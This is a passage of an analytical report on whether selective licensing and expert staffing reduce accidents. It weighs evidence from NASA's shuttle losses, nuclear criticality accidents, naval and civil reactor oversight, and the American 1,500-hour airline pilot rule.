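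Another weakness is how the organisations were selected. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the Berkeley group decided in advance that its organisations were highly reliable, rather than sorting a large sample into reliable and unreliable ones. The group therefore could not tell whether accident-prone organisations had the same habits. La Porte and Rochlin replied that there were already plenty of studies of failures and very few of success. That was a good reason to do the research, but it does not make up for the missing comparison.

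O'Neil and Kriz (2013), in *Do High-Reliability Systems Have Lower Error Rates?*, used statistics on American commercial aviation to test whether accident rates fell as the air traffic control system acquired the features of high reliability. They found a small but statistically significant link. O'Neil (2009), in *Building Low-Error Public Transportation Systems*, had earlier drawn up a scale of such features from 76 years of the system's history. Aircraft, radar and weather forecasting also improved over those decades, and their effects are hard to separate in the history of a single system. The result is some evidence that organisation matters, but not that it explains most of the improvement.

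O'Neil's history also suggests that such organisations rarely develop in isolation. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, answers to the transport secretary's office and an inspector general. An independent board also investigates accidents and openly criticises the agency. A closed group of experts would lack that outside pressure.

There is little evidence that other organisations have succeeded by imitating high-reliability organisations. Dom Cooper, writing for the safety magazine *SHP*, gives the example of BP, which issued a guide and training materials to make its staff more alert to danger. BP left its top executives out of the effort and underfunded the changes. Explosions at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 killed 26 people.

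### Challenger

NASA's shuttle programme employed some of the best-trained engineers in the world, yet it lost two shuttles. This challenges the belief that expertise is enough to prevent major accidents. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation, so the losses do not refute the group's findings.

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift each space shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, cold had stiffened the O-rings in one joint of Challenger's right booster, and they failed to seal. Flame burned through to the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven crew members died.

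Engineers first found a scorched O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers then tested how much damage a ring could survive, found a margin of safety and classified the problem as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. The managers had followed NASA's procedures, and engineers who later objected had helped to approve earlier flights. Tight budgets and schedules influenced what everyone considered reasonable, and because the work was divided, few people saw the whole pattern.

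In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could kill people. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers replied that the data were inconclusive because rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

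The presidential commission led by William Rogers found that the engineers and managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings. Across all flights, damage occurred on all four with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3 percent. The engineers had reached the right conclusion but had not assembled the evidence that could have persuaded their managers.

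Redundancy contributed to the mistake. Leveson and colleagues note that the second O-ring gave decision-makers confidence that Challenger would survive if the first failed. But both rings were in the same cold joint, and the first ring's failure led the second to fail.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights would be less than one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39 percent on the engineers' estimate.

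### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and flew 87 successful missions. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle reached orbit and its crew worked there for two weeks. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

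The foam's history closely resembled that of the O-rings. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than four-fifths of the missions with usable photographs. Because foam loss had never destroyed a shuttle, managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam dented a booster on another flight, but launches continued.

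Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and tried three times to get military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers either cancelled the requests or did not pursue them. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model based on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it. They judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

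The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Managers again treated past success as evidence of safety. They also again expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring the programme to prove that it was safe. In 1986 engineers had to prove that cold would make the seals fail. In 2003 managers would not request photographs that could have shown damage until engineers had evidence of it. The Rogers commission had recommended an independent safety organisation, but in 2003 safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

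Schedule pressure also continued. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of which had backups, and that NASA was flying with over 3,000 waivers for problems it had not fully resolved.

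## What does the nuclear record show?

Two lost shuttles are too few to compare different kinds of staff. Nuclear work has had more accidents, some among physicists and some among factory workers. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 criticality accidents between 1945 and 1999. A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, usually with a burst of radiation. The review leaves out accidents at large power reactors.

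Uranium or plutonium sustains a chain reaction when enough of the neutrons it releases split more atoms. This depends on the amount of material and also on its shape, because neutrons escape more easily from a long thin body than from a compact one. Water or dense metal nearby reflects neutrons back and makes a chain reaction more likely. The resulting burst of radiation seldom damages the building, but it can kill someone standing beside the material.

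### Physicists and plant workers

Of the 60 accidents, 38 happened in research reactors and critical experiments, where physicists deliberately bring material close to a chain reaction or start one. The other 22 happened in processing plants, where workers dissolve, purify and store uranium or plutonium and try never to get close to a chain reaction.

| | Reactors and critical experiments | Processing plants |
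|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 38 | 22 |
| Operating staff | Usually experts in criticality physics | Usually not experts in it |
| Accidents up to 1965 | 31 | 16 |
| Accidents from 1966 to 1999 | 7 | 6 |
| Deaths | 12 | 9 |

These totals do not show that physicists are more dangerous than plant workers, because almost nobody counted the experiments or batches that went well, and the physicists had the riskier task. A rare exception is Lady Godiva, a machine at Los Alamos that produced short bursts of neutrons. It had well over 1,000 controlled bursts and two accidental ones. No plant has a comparable count. Both groups also worked at sites that governments ran or licensed, so the list cannot show what unlicensed people would have done.

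Three of the twelve deaths in the first column were of military operators, not physicists. They died in 1961 at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. In that design, a single rod was enough to cause an explosion.

Still, the leading laboratories had accidents despite their expertise. McLaughlin and colleagues report that 12 of the 38 accidents happened at Los Alamos, where physicists had designed the first atomic bombs.

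### What distance changed at Los Alamos

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. As he held the last brick over the top, the neutron counters showed that adding it would set off a chain reaction. As he drew it back, it slipped and fell onto the centre. He pushed it off at once, but he had received about 510 rem of radiation, a dose that kills many people even with treatment, and he died within a month.

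Nine months later his colleague Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar assembly with the same ball of plutonium. He lowered a beryllium shell over it and held one edge up with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem. Few people had more experience with such experiments, and Slotin knew how Daghlian had died.

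Los Alamos then stopped assembling critical masses by hand and moved the operators to a control room a quarter of a mile away. The list includes 12 accidents at the laboratory. Two of the four in 1945 and 1946 killed someone, but none of the eight from 1949 to 1962 did. Hugh Paxton, who worked there, writes in the foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues' review that the accidental bursts during remote operation were harmless because of the distance.

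The experts kept making mistakes. In April 1952 two people independently made the same error when they calculated how many uranium plates a machine could safely bring together, so the second calculation didn't expose the mistake. Nobody plotted the graph that the rules required, which would have exposed it. The remotely controlled machine assembled too many plates, but nobody received any radiation. Remote control greatly reduced the harm per accident, but its effect on the accident rate is unknown without a count of experiments.

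Elsewhere, experts still worked within reach of the material. On 5 April 1968, two qualified specialists at the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 stayed late to repeat that day's experiment. The only change was to put a plastic ball in the hollow centre of a uranium shell. The senior man expected the ball to have little effect. He had written the procedure himself and had disregarded a basic rule that every unmeasured system should be treated as critical.

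They also left the lower half of the surrounding reflector too close to the uranium and did not switch the warning instrument back on. The control room was empty, and nobody had told the radiation safety officer about the experiment. The senior specialist lowered the upper half of the reflector with a hoist while his colleague guided it with both hands. The chain reaction began just before the upper half made contact. One man died after three days and the other after 54. Both men had theatre tickets for that evening, and investigators blamed the accident on overconfidence and haste.

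In 1997, at the weapons laboratory in Sarov, an expert working alone rebuilt an experiment from a 1972 logbook and copied the width of a copper reflector as 265 millimetres instead of 205. He died within three days. A competence test would hardly have excluded him, since such tests are meant to select people with his expertise.

### Three workers and a tank

The accident at the JCO fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, better supports the case for expertise. In September 1999, three workers were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 percent for an experimental reactor. The licensed procedure called for tall, narrow storage columns, which let enough neutrons escape to prevent a sustained chain reaction. The drain under the columns was about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers. The workers instead used a wide tank that was easier to empty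 and had a stirrer.

Each batch had a limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium. The workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and two more the next morning. The chain reaction started as they finished pouring the seventh. It continued for about 20 hours, until emergency teams drained the surrounding cooling water that had been reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two of the workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210.

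McLaughlin and colleagues report that people at every level of JCO had a weak understanding of what causes a chain reaction. Better training would probably have saved two lives. But the company's wish to work faster also contributed. In its own instructions, it had already replaced the licensed dissolving vessel with steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The company and its regulator had also accepted that a criticality accident was not credible, so the plant had no criticality alarm system and had to borrow neutron detectors from nearby institutes.

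### Why plant accidents became rarer

The review's "Observations and Lessons Learned" covers only the 22 plant accidents. It attributes each accident to several causes, with human error always dominant. Supervisors, senior managers and regulators bore part of the responsibility each time. Equipment failure was never the sole cause, and no accident resulted from a faulty calculation by the specialists who set the plants' safety limits.

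In the plant accidents, unlike in the experiments, workers often did not know how much material they had or where it was. In the earliest, at the Soviet Mayak plant in 1953, a vessel logged as empty already held plutonium solution. In 1965 a Mayak operator telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 but, through a misunderstanding, was given the figure for batch 1826, which was about 138 times too low. He then loaded more than seven times the permitted amount. The experimenters at Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov had the parts in front of them but misjudged or miscopied what they were building. Both groups of accidents involved haste and broken rules.

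Fear of punishment also contributed to accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues say at least one person died because a supervisor was anxious to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed, and they recommend rules that encourage people to report their own mistakes. Their description fits an accident at Mayak in December 1968. Workers used improvised equipment to pour plutonium solution into an unsuitable vessel, which caused a burst of radiation, and one of them lost both legs and a hand. After the evacuation, the shift supervisor tricked the radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone and caused another burst. He died about a month later.

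The yearly rate of plant accidents then fell by about 90 percent. There were 15 accidents between 1957 and 1965 and six in the next 34 years. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all the vessels in Soviet plants were wide, because wide vessels hold more and so raise production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them with safer shapes. A narrow vessel protects workers even if they don't know why it is narrow, but only if they use it, which workers at JCO did not, and only while it keeps its shape. At Novosibirsk in 1997, a chain reaction started in tanks that had apparently bulged over many years.

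The figures do not isolate the effect of the new vessels, because in the same period managers appointed criticality specialists to support the plants, and physicists published data on critical masses and drew up the first safety standards. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, credits standards, better design, shared lessons, closer oversight and a questioning attitude. Nobody has estimated how much each contributed. Experts helped, but much of their contribution was equipment and rules that made other people's work safer, and plants could benefit from these without restricting the work to physicists.

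Official oversight was sometimes only nominal, so restricting the work to licence holders did not ensure that anyone checked how they did it. When a worker died at the Wood River Junction plant in Rhode Island in 1964, the plant had been running for 131 days without a visit from the regulator. Before the Novosibirsk accident, regulators went 13 years without knowing that the plant had changed its safety limits.

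### Rickover's navy

The United States Navy's reactor programme is the best-known example used to argue for strict selection. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982 and personally interviewed thousands of officer candidates, rejecting many with good records. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and six more at a working reactor on land, and then had to qualify again on their own ship.

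Selection was only one part of Rickover's system. His office also controlled the design, construction, maintenance and disposal of the reactors, and the training of their crews. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a ship at sea could not easily overrule him on a technical question. His representatives in shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. Examining boards visited ships, usually once a year, and tested the crews with drills.

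The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia held up the naval reactor programme as an example to NASA. It noted that the programme's managers asked for minority opinions and faulted themselves if nobody offered any. The programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the errors behind the Challenger accident.

The Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. That is a strong record, but if the true rate were one accident in 2,300 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 7,000. The Navy is also the main source for this record, and much of the detail is secret.

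A fleet can have a good reactor safety record and still lose submarines. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with 228 people aboard in total, and it attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. On Thresher, a pipe probably burst, and the reactor then shut down, as its protective systems required. The shutdown was safe for the reactor but left the crew without the power they needed to drive the boat to the surface.

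The Soviet submarine record is much worse. In 1961 the reactor of K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crewmen built one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died within weeks. Nine men died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968. In 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor lid too far, pulled the control rods out with it and started a chain reaction. The explosion killed ten people.

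This contrast is weak evidence for selection because the Soviet Navy was also selective. It chose its nuclear officers, trained them at special centres and kept everyone else out. The two navies differed in many other ways. The Soviet Union built its submarines in a hurry to catch up, and most had two reactors. K-27 had an unusual design with liquid-metal cooling, and K-19 had no backup cooling, a problem that an American crew would also have faced. Conscripts made up part of the Soviet crews. Secrecy kept many lessons from the people who needed them, as it later kept a known design fault from the operators at Chernobyl.

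Rickover also applied selection, training, central authority and inspection together, so there is no American naval crew with the other three but without his selection to compare against. Inspection remained necessary. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton, who had passed through the same selection and training as everyone else, had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records.

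### What changed after Three Mile Island

When the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, all four operators in the control room held federal licences and had served in the nuclear navy, where they had trained on different reactors. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

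The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, fill completely. Water rushing towards the open valve raised the level in the tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the operators had made the accident worse by following their training.

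In September 1977, 18 months before the Pennsylvania accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also reduced the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so when the Pennsylvania valve failed.

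The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, criticised the operators' training, the control room, the utility and the federal regulator. Regulators then required changes to equipment and emergency procedures, and utilities built simulators that reproduced their own control rooms. Operators could now practise handling multiple failures instead of mainly the large, simple ones that designers had worried about.

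In late 1979 the utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its first president had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. INPO collects incident reports from each plant and sends the lessons to the others, which had not happened after Davis-Besse. It also accredits training. About every two years it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to watch the work and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

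INPO therefore allowed more people to inspect a plant but not to run one. Its members have good reason to be strict with one another, since a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close them all. But the detailed reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the inspections are.

Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Earlier reviews by INPO and the regulator had missed it.

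American reactors have run more steadily since the reforms. They produced 61 percent of their design capacity in the 1970s and 92 percent in the 2000s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every utility with a reactor joined, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The new equipment, simulators and regulations also arrived in the same years, and engineers had gained decades of experience with the same machines.

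There is a little evidence that longer regulatory reviews make reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactor licensing, found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Reviews tended to be longer where state governments were more involved. These are correlations, and reactors with longer reviews may also have had more cautious owners or later designs.

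### Selling reactors and merging their owners

Until American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the country's reactors, and most utilities had only one or two. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Some companies bought many reactors, and the three largest came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity, according to Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*.

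The sales and mergers therefore happened together. The sales changed the owners' incentives, because a regulated utility could pass most of the cost of an idle reactor on to its customers and the new owners could not. The mergers put more reactors under each company, and only they count as concentration here. Neither change affected who could qualify as an operator, and the same federal regulator and INPO inspected the plants before and after.

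Davis and Wolfram found that output rose more at sold reactors than at unsold ones over the same years, by about ten percentage points of capacity. This was mainly because the sold reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods. In a preliminary draft, they also found that companies that ran more reactors did somewhat better, but consolidation explained very little of the gain.

The draft includes a limited test of safety. Sold reactors had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent. The two economists acknowledge that such shutdowns are a poor measure of meltdown risk.

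*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a similar comparison and found that safety improved after reactors were sold. Sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure among workers and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The plants also produced more electricity during this time, so the improvements did not come from running the reactors less.

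The likely reason is that an unsafe event can shut down a plant, which then earns nothing. At typical prices in the 2000s, a large two-reactor plant lost about $120,000 for each hour of lost production. Unlike the developers in the racing models, a reactor owner is not competing to finish first, and it loses money whenever the regulator orders a shutdown. Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down unsafe plants. She also warns that her estimates are imprecise, that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that an owner about to close a plant may neglect repairs.

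Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the effect on initiating events after correcting what they regarded as problems in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The benefit is not well established, because it depends so heavily on those two years. But their results do not show that the sales made reactors less safe, which opponents had feared.

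Comparisons of plants before and after a sale may also be biased. Ten reactors had shutdowns of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of them were later sold. Plants tend to improve after an unusually bad period, whoever owns them. Davis and Wolfram obtained similar results for output when they excluded these reactors. It is harder to be confident that such a check would detect this bias for safety events, because they are far less common.

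None of these safety estimates isolates the effect of having fewer operators. Hausman studied the sales, as did Lei and Tsai, while Davis and Wolfram compared large and small owners on output rather than safety. A company with many reactors can move experienced staff between them and learn from its own incidents, but it can also repeat one bad practice at every plant. To measure the net effect on safety, researchers would need to study mergers between owners whose incentives stayed the same.

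## What does the aviation record show?

American officials count accidents and estimate the hours flown, so aviation has accident rates, which most nuclear work lacks. Pilots also hold several grades of licence, and in 2013 the United States sharply raised the entry requirements for one group of pilots.

### Private flying and the airlines

People usually compare the airlines with general aviation. The *Statistical Reviews* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, use that term for all civil flying except airline, commuter and charter operations. Much of it is private flying, but it also includes flight schools, company aircraft and crop-spraying.

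General aviation had an estimated 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2024, the lowest rate since tracking began in 2009, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025). For calendar year 2024, the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* lists a rate of 0.721 for general aviation and 0.0 for the scheduled major airlines, which had no deaths.

Airlines can go a year without a death even when flying carries some risk. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, and 67 people died. U.S. airlines fly roughly 20 million hours a year. If their true rate were 0.015 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, they would have a 5 percent chance of getting through a year without one. But even that rate is about one forty-fifth of the general aviation rate. At the general aviation rate, the airlines would have about 140 fatal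 accidents a year.

The gap does not measure the effect of licensing, because private pilots need licences too. The comparison is between two grades of licence, and airline flying differs in at least four other ways:

- **Aircraft.** Many private aircraft have one piston engine, so an engine failure means a forced landing. An airliner can climb on one engine, and it carries equipment that warns of high ground and other aircraft.
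- **Crew.** A private pilot usually flies alone. An airliner has a second pilot who can notice a mistake or take over.
- **Dispatch.** A licensed dispatcher and the captain must both agree that an airline flight can go ahead safely. A private pilot who wants to get home decides alone.
- **Maintenance.** Airlines follow a continuous programme that the regulator has approved, while many private aircraft need only a yearly inspection.

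Nobody has separated these influences, because airlines have all of them and most private pilots have none. Modest effects can multiply into a large gap. If the licence and the other four differences each halved the accident rate independently, airlines would be 32 times safer, but the licence alone would make them only twice as safe. Measuring accidents per flight hour also favours airlines, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing and airliners spend most of their time cruising.

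The type of work also affects accident rates. Crop-spraying pilots are mostly professionals with commercial licences, but they fly a few metres above the ground, among trees and power lines. They had 1.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2024, according to the NAAA's *FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released*. That is twice the general aviation average.

### The Colgan crash and the 1,500-hour rule

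A better test of licensing would be to raise the entry requirement while leaving the aircraft, crews and airlines unchanged. The closest example is the American "1,500-hour rule", which Congress passed after a crash in 2009.

On 12 February that year, a turboprop that Colgan Air was flying for Continental Airlines lost speed on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn the pilots that the wings were about to stall, or stop producing enough lift. The captain should have pushed the nose down, but he pulled back on the column. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

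Neither pilot was a novice. The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the first officer 2,244, according to the NTSB's accident report, quoted in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues. The captain had only 111 hours on that type of aircraft, while the first officer had 774.

Accounts of their experience when Colgan hired them are less consistent. The aviation news site The Air Current reports that on the cockpit recording, the captain remembered having about 625 hours and the first officer mentioned 1,600. Werfelman (2012), in *A Measure of Time*, puts the first officer's figure below 1,500. The recording also showed the pilots chatting during the approach, when the rules allowed only talk about the flight. Both were tired, and the captain had failed several flight tests and concealed some of those failures from Colgan.

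The NTSB made 25 new recommendations after the crash, and none concerned total flight hours. But the victims' families and the pilots' unions campaigned for stricter qualifications, and in August 2010 Congress required airline first officers to hold the same grade of certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. First officers had previously needed only a commercial licence, which took 250 hours, or as few as 190 at some approved schools. Pilots can qualify for the higher certificate with 750 hours if they trained in the military, 1,000 if they have a bachelor's degree in aviation, or 1,250 if they have an associate's degree.

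The hours requirement took effect in August 2013. It restricted who could work as an airline pilot but did not limit the number of airlines or change who could inspect them. It increased the experience airlines required by less than the change in legal minimums suggests. The average regional airline already asked for about 750 hours, according to the FAA's proposal for implementing the law, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2012).

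### The union's figure and the regulator's finding

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, says the 1,500-hour rule has saved lives. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an article for the union, reports that American airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the rule, and that the fatality rate fell 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024.

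Deaths fell, but the decline began too early for the hours requirement to explain all of it. When the requirement took effect, American passenger airlines had already gone more than four years without a fatal crash. Supporters could reply that airlines raised their standards in anticipation, or that airlines were hiring so little that few novices were joining.

Many of the earlier deaths also had nothing to do with pilots' experience. Four crashes between 1994 and 2000 killed 560 people, about half of the union's total. Investigators traced them to a rudder fault, a cargo fire, a fuel-tank explosion and a worn part in the tail. A narrower figure from the union largely avoids this problem. According to Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*, the union said in 2022 that only one passenger had died since 2010 in an accident to which pilots' performance contributed. That is still a great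 improvement on the previous decade, but it does not show which reform produced it.

The 2010 law also required new limits on working hours, a database of pilots' training records and formal systems for managing safety. A separate rule, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), added training in stall recovery and in monitoring the other pilot. These measures address the Colgan crew's failings more directly than a minimum number of flight hours does.

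The FAA judged the hours requirement much less favourably than the union did. Its accident investigation office examined accidents in which the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours and found no relationship between them and the new certificate requirement. Other parts of the new regulations addressed the problems that caused these accidents. The final version of the regulations, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), therefore lists no identifiable accident benefits for the requirement.

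| Part of the reform | Cost over 20 years | Safety benefit over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with 1,500 hours | $6.4 billion, less $2.3 billion saved by the exceptions | None identified |
| New training course and qualification on the specific aircraft | $313 million | $577 million |

The regulator thus expected specific training to prevent accidents, but not extra hours by themselves. Staff forecast these benefits by reading the reports on past accidents and judging how likely the whole package of reforms would have been to prevent each one. They put the likelihood at roughly 35 percent for the Colgan crash. They gave three accidents a high score and concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome. In all three, neither the captain nor the first officer met the new minimums for their posts.

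The finding of no relationship is also weaker than it sounds. Of the 31 airline accidents that the FAA used to estimate benefits, seven (23 percent) involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours, but nobody reported what share of flights such pilots made. A 23 percent share of accidents would be alarming if they made 5 percent of flights, but unremarkable if they made a quarter. Staff had also chosen the 31 accidents as ones that the reforms might have prevented, so they were not a random sample.

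The rule is harder to assess because it also made qualified pilots scarce and raised their pay. The Air Current reports that first officers at regional airlines started on about $21 per flight hour in 2009, while two regional airlines offered $90 in 2022. The Colgan first officer had told her captain that she earned less than $16,000 in her first year. She was ill on the day of the crash, but calling in sick would have meant paying for a hotel. Better-paid pilots who are hard to replace can more easily refuse to fly when they are ill or tired, so the rule could have improved safety even if they learned nothing from the extra hours.

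Airlines may also move some flights outside the rule. Perkinson describes how the regional airline SkyWest set up a subsidiary to operate scheduled passenger flights in 30-seat jets under the regulations for commuter operators. The union regards this as a way around the 1,500-hour requirement. These flights do not yet have an accident record that would show whether they are less safe.

### Fifty accidents without a comparison group

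Boss and colleagues examined 50 major accidents on U.S. airlines between 1991 and 2010. Ninety-six percent of the first officers had at least 2,000 flight hours. The other two had 1,096 and 1,420, and investigators did not cite the pilots' performance as a cause of either accident. Boss and colleagues conclude that these findings do not support the idea that a 1,500-hour minimum would improve safety.

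The conclusion doesn't follow, because the study includes no flights that ended safely. Boss and colleagues call it a case-control study, a design that normally compares people who had an accident with similar people who did not. But they compared 34 accidents in which investigators blamed the pilots at least partly with 16 in which investigators did not. That could show which pilots contribute to accidents once an accident has happened, but it cannot give the accident rate of low-hour pilots, whose share of flights is again unknown. Boss and colleagues acknowledge that there were probably very few low-hour pilots.

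Two low-hour first officers are also too few for the study's statistical test, which found a significant difference between them and high-hour first officers (p = 0.035). If hours made no difference, there would be about a 10 percent chance that both low-hour pilots were in the 16 accidents not blamed on pilots.

The study also found that first officers with only a commercial licence were involved in three of the 31 accidents between 1991 and 2000, but in nine of the 19 between 2001 and 2010. It does not give their share of flights for comparison, but other figures allow a rough estimate. The FAA estimates that around 2010, about 85 percent of first officers at regional airlines and 15 percent at other airlines lacked the higher certificate. American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* (2012) reports that regional airlines operated roughly half of all flights at American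 airports. Its author works with a regional airline and opposes the rule, but the proportion is not in dispute. On these figures, first officers without the certificate would have been on about half of all flights, and they were involved in 47 percent of the accidents.

This suggests that first officers without the higher certificate were no more dangerous than those with it, but 19 accidents are too few to reveal a moderate difference. The comparison also doesn't directly test the effect of flight hours, because many pilots without the certificate, including the Colgan first officer, had more than 1,500 hours.

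### Watching low-hour pilots at work

Pilots can be compared by how they perform on ordinary flights as well as by their accidents. Melanie Todd and Matthew Thomas of the University of South Australia did this with observations from 287 short-haul jet flights at an Australian airline, in a study described by Werfelman. They classed first officers with up to 1,500 hours and captains with up to 5,000 as low-hour pilots. Observers sat in the cockpit and recorded every error and every outside threat, such as bad weather. They also rated how well the crew communicated, made decisions and shared the work.

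One measure was whether the aircraft was stable on its final approach. At 1,000 feet and at 500 feet, observers checked its speed, rate of descent, engine thrust, landing configuration and flight path, and whether the pilots had finished their briefings and checklists. Low-hour and high-hour pilots did equally well. The observers recorded 811 errors, nearly three per flight, and found no significant difference in how the two groups handled errors and threats. The main difference was that low-hour first officers left the autopilot on until an average of 655 feet, compared with 1,168 feet for more experienced ones.

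The pairing of captain and first officer made a small difference. The flight counts below are estimates that assume the airline paired pilots at random.

| Captain | First officer | Flights (estimated) | How the crew differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hour | Low-hour | 7 | Lowest scores for cooperation |
| High-hour | Low-hour | 41 | Low scores for monitoring and cross-checking |
| Low-hour | High-hour | 36 | No difference reported |
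| High-hour | High-hour | 203 | No difference reported |

Todd and Thomas warn that the differences between pairings may be due to chance. The result for cooperation is particularly uncertain if only about seven flights had two low-hour pilots. If that result is real, it supports a rule about which pilots can fly together more than it supports a minimum number of hours for every pilot.

The study is good evidence that low-hour pilots at a large airline can handle normal flights. It provides little evidence about emergencies, where experience might matter most. Captains may also have kept the harder flights for themselves, and pilots tend to be careful when somebody is watching.

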